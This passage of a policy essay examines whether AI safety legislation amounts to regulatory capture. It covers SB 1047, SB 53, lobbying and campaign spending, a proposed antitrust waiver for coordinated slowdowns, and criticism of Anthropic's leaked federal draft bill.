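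If Meta stopped releasing its best models for this reason, startups that build on those models would suffer even though the bill did not apply to them. Mowshowitz thought this was the only coherent account of how the bill could hurt small companies, and he accepted the consequence. He wrote that any handicap for open models would arise "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous". This holds only if courts judge the danger accurately. A developer who cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable may withhold a safe model.

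In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress argued that an earlier version of the bill favoured large companies because it put heavier duties on original models than on derivative ones, which it said large companies prefer. The objection is strange, since frontier companies train their own models and startups mostly build on those models.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, made a more careful case in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, which addressed the bill's original text from early 2024. Mowshowitz had written that only companies like Meta and Mistral might have to worry. Ball pointed out that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old, probably with fewer than 50 employees. He expected more such companies to match GPT-4 and fall under the law as computing became cheaper. He added that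 a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe could be charged with perjury, and that even a successful defence might ruin a young company.

Mowshowitz answered that a statement is perjury only if the speaker knows it is false. The amendments then removed the perjury provision, and the $100 million threshold addressed much of Ball's complaint about startups, because a company that matched GPT-4 for less than that would have been exempt. Even so, Ball had himself proposed that developers of frontier models report to the government.

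In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball considered how regulators behave once they exist. By then the bill had its $100 million threshold, but it still included the division. He imagined an official there with little to do because few models are catastrophically dangerous. In his scenario, parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask politicians to act. The official has expertise in the same models and a budget to defend, so the official finds fault with a developer's safety paperwork, and the legislature rewards the division with more power. At that point the bill set no minimum cost for retrained models, so the division could also lower their threshold until it covered nearly every model used in schools or law firms.

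In Ball's story of regulatory capture, the beneficiaries are teachers, doctors and lawyers who want protection from AI, and the AI companies are among the victims. When a reader raised the possibility that the companies might capture the division as well, Ball replied that it seemed "quite likely" because their fees would pay its staff.

Legislators removed the division in August and set the $10 million minimum for retrained models, so most of this scenario no longer applied. Near the end of the session, Ball argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the basic structure had survived, with unelected officials still writing vague guidelines and developers still liable for other people's crimes. The guidelines were voluntary by then, though a future legislature could have made them binding.

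### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the most expensive models although "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The exemption for cheaper models that he objected to was meant partly to protect small companies.

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom. Newsom had earlier worried that the bill would have a chilling effect, and a broader bill would have met even more resistance. Mowshowitz suspected lobbying or presidential ambition, and when Newsom turned to rules about how people use AI, he concluded that a16z had influenced the governor, who "has been regulatory captured". He was guessing at a motive from an outcome, much as Thompson had done from the signatures on the extinction statement.

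Mowshowitz had a better argument about what would come next. Newsom, like Ng, seemed to want to regulate applications. Mowshowitz thought this would be far worse for small companies, because every business that deployed AI would have to follow a growing list of rules, whatever the size of its model. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but shared this fear. He pointed out that California already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

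## What if an AI company asks for regulation itself?

Mowshowitz inferred from the fight over SB 1047 that the big companies did not expect the bill to give them control of the market. That inference doesn't apply when a company supports a law. Anthropic is the obvious test case, because it has endorsed AI laws, paid for political campaigns for them and drafted a bill for Congress. The state law it endorsed did little to keep competitors out. Its federal draft drew a different complaint, made by Mowshowitz himself, that the company was protecting itself with rules that were too weak.

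### SB 53 and Sacks's charge

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require audits.

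Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier labs already followed, and it praised the exemptions for startups. Complying would therefore cost Anthropic little, so its endorsement is weak evidence of good motives. But the law also does little to keep out competitors. A startup with $10 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties, and for any company that is subject to them, the largest fine for a violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

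In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about being afraid of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Amodei answered that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them, and that SB 53 exempted startups.

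Mowshowitz rejected the charge too. The reply he had used for SB 1047 fits SB 53 even better, since the later law requires less of developers and has an explicit revenue threshold. But Sacks was partly right about Anthropic's role in the states. In December 2026 Amodei wrote that after SB 53 the company had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in an Illinois law, according to the Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026). This confirms that Anthropic lobbied for state laws, but whether those laws damaged startups depends on which companies they covered.

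### Political spending

Both sides also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network supports one national framework instead of separate state laws. The first candidate it tried to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models.

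In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei has since called Anthropic's spending a counterweight to Leading the Future. On these early figures, the opponents of state regulation had about five times as much money. Some of it came from an executive of the company that critics had accused in 2023 of wanting regulation.

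Anthropic also had to describe its lobbying to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the filing, in which the company warns that the rules it supports could raise its costs or "slow our growth relative to competitors". A company seeking regulatory capture would hope for the opposite. The statement deserves more weight than a press release because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But companies list almost anything that might hurt their business in such filings, and Anthropic did not estimate in this one how likely the harm is. Lansing concluded that Anthropic wants regulation as long as it keeps control of what the rules contain.

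### Slowing down together

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most capable models, which Amodei called pacing the frontier. They wanted an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate, and a government approval process for models. Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI czar in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told them to slow down without either. He wrote that they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability and the market already disciplined them. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

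Sacks's challenge has some force. No law stops a company from training its next model more slowly, and an executive who believes the model might kill everyone has a reason to slow down whatever competitors decide. But a lab that slows down alone may fall behind, and the danger would remain if another lab built the same system a few months later. Amodei's long-standing strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier so that other companies copy its safety practices.

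Mowshowitz supports an antitrust waiver. Each lab might be willing to slow down if the others did, but American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but an agreement between the two companies might get them into legal trouble. A waiver would remove that obstacle without requiring the government to decide how fast anyone should go.

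The objection is that such an agreement could be very profitable. Labs spend heavily on training partly because their competitors do. If they all agreed to train less, they could save that money and keep selling their existing models, perhaps at higher prices, while customers waited longer for better ones. Executives would ask for the same waiver whether they were frightened of AI or wanted to form a cartel, so the request is weak evidence of their motives.

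The terms of the waiver would matter more. Congress could limit it to agreements about dangerous capabilities, have officials supervise the meetings, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and set an expiry date. These limits would reduce the risk of a cartel but not remove it, because delaying a product restricts supply. Companies that refused to join would catch up during the slowdown, so the members would soon want the government to bind those companies too. A voluntary pause could therefore lead to the licensing that Ng had warned about.

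Sacks's alternative, product liability, avoids the cartel but works badly for extinction, because a company pays damages after the harm and a court can't collect more than the company owns. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company from releasing a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it adds much less when the feared accident would kill everyone who could sue. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

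### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had based it on the Advanced AI Framework, a policy framework from June. When the framework appeared, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. Congress was meanwhile negotiating a deal that would preempt state AI laws in exchange for online safety rules.

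Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

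These conditions must all be met, so they exclude a lot. A judge who believed that a model had a one in ten chance of escaping human control in five years might still find that the risk was not imminent. The danger that most worries Mowshowitz could therefore fail the test, even though the draft explicitly names loss of control.

Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

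Independent evaluators would inspect the labs and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce would have no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The ban on payment by result would not remove the incentive to be lenient, because an evaluator paid a flat fee would still want the lab to hire it again.

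The draft would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, and the Illinois law it had helped pass. States could still protect children and civil rights. Hashim noted that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt much the same laws. Anthropic's draft would go further and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the federal rules proved inadequate, only Congress could strengthen them. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic had written that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed.

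Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on AI companies' security, and it addressed containment failures and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

### Mowshowitz's criticism and Anthropic's defence

In his first analysis, published on 17 October, Mowshowitz wrote in a passage Hashim quotes that Anthropic "is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had reason to be afraid. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, and the legal publication Lawfare reported that in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A clause that forbids other agencies to suspend a model would make a repeat less likely, but it would also protect every other lab, including any that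 should be stopped.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, defended the draft that weekend. He said it translated the June framework into legal language, which congressional offices had wanted to see, and left out some things the company would like in a law. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the blocking procedure to the way courts handle urgent risks from chemicals or unsafe workplaces, and said the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. That last claim seems to conflict with the clause against suspension by other agencies, unless the clause has exceptions.

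In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that chemicals and workplaces involve ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court later. Even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He took the danger of government abuse seriously and thought the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model had done lasting damage. But he noted that the evaluator the lab had picked would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Anthropic had to know this, he wrote, so the draft "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests".

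Cimino said that the harm thresholds came directly from California law. The numbers match, but SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company's published plan has to address, while the draft uses them to define when the government may intervene. A high threshold therefore protects the company much more in the draft. Mowshowitz considered the complaints about the thresholds valid. He described the thresholds as an old compromise between industry and people worried about AI, and thought the balance of power had since changed.

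Cimino said Anthropic had always wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said the company had to offer something to members of Congress who would only pass a bill that limited regulation somewhere. He promised to revise the wording to leave states a larger role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz thought this answer was better than a full defence but still unacceptable, because the draft did not contain a very strong standard. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

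The same post reproduces Amodei's reply to Calvin, who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that worried him, including the draft. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety over the past year. It had helped to pass SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version. It had also built strict safeguards against biological weapons, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", though he suspected that other considerations had compelled several of them. A company that wanted only to capture its regulator would have had easier ways to do it.

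In early December Amodei went further and took responsibility for two mistakes, 凤凰网 reports: packaging the text to look like a complete bill, and making the preemption language too broad. He also admitted that he had never read the draft, explaining that it was not a serious attempt to pass a law and that he would have read every word of a real bill twice, as he had with SB 1047. In October a company spokesperson had described the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Amodei may be describing his own intentions accurately, but congressional staff who received the text could reasonably have thought it was what Anthropic wanted.

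His post angered people who thought the head of an AI company should not be designing laws. Some accused him of using regulation to suppress open-weight competitors. Merchant (2026) had already called the draft "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* and objected to any lab writing its own laws.

### Strict rules and weak rules

Merchant's and Ng's objections concern opposite dangers, though they can sound alike. Ng's charge was about strict rules, while most critics of Anthropic's draft feared that a large company would obtain weak rules that blocked stricter ones.

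One analysis did read the draft in Ng's way. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), from a Chinese business site, argued that the draft would make it expensive for newcomers to reach the frontier, while Anthropic already had the safety staff and procedures. But the site also reported that the June framework would apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI qualified. Startups would be exempt, as they would have been under SB 1047.

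Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules. For their 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about how AI companies influence policy. The main fears were that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The interviewees named these channels most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
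|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management: control over what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: deference to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample is also small, at 17 people. The channels still help sort the accusations. Ng's story about fear of extinction is a case of agenda-setting, but so is a campaign to persuade officials that regulation will hand victory to China. Circulating a draft bill is advocacy. A lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator would have some control over what officials learn.

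The philosopher Thomas Metcalf reached a conclusion closer to Ng's in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*. He argued that companies with a stake in AI safety rules would probably capture them, that this would be harmful, and that legislators should look for ways to reduce the risk. His argument is about incentives, so it also applies to sincere companies. Anthropic's draft suggests how this could happen. The company had supported regulation for years, and when it wrote a bill, it solved its own problem with the government first.

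Which kind of capture seems worse depends largely on how dangerous AI is. A weak federal law does little harm if extinction is as unlikely as Ng thinks, but if Mowshowitz is right about the danger, a law that stops the states from acting and makes it hard for the federal government to act could be far worse than one that keeps a few startups from competing with Google.
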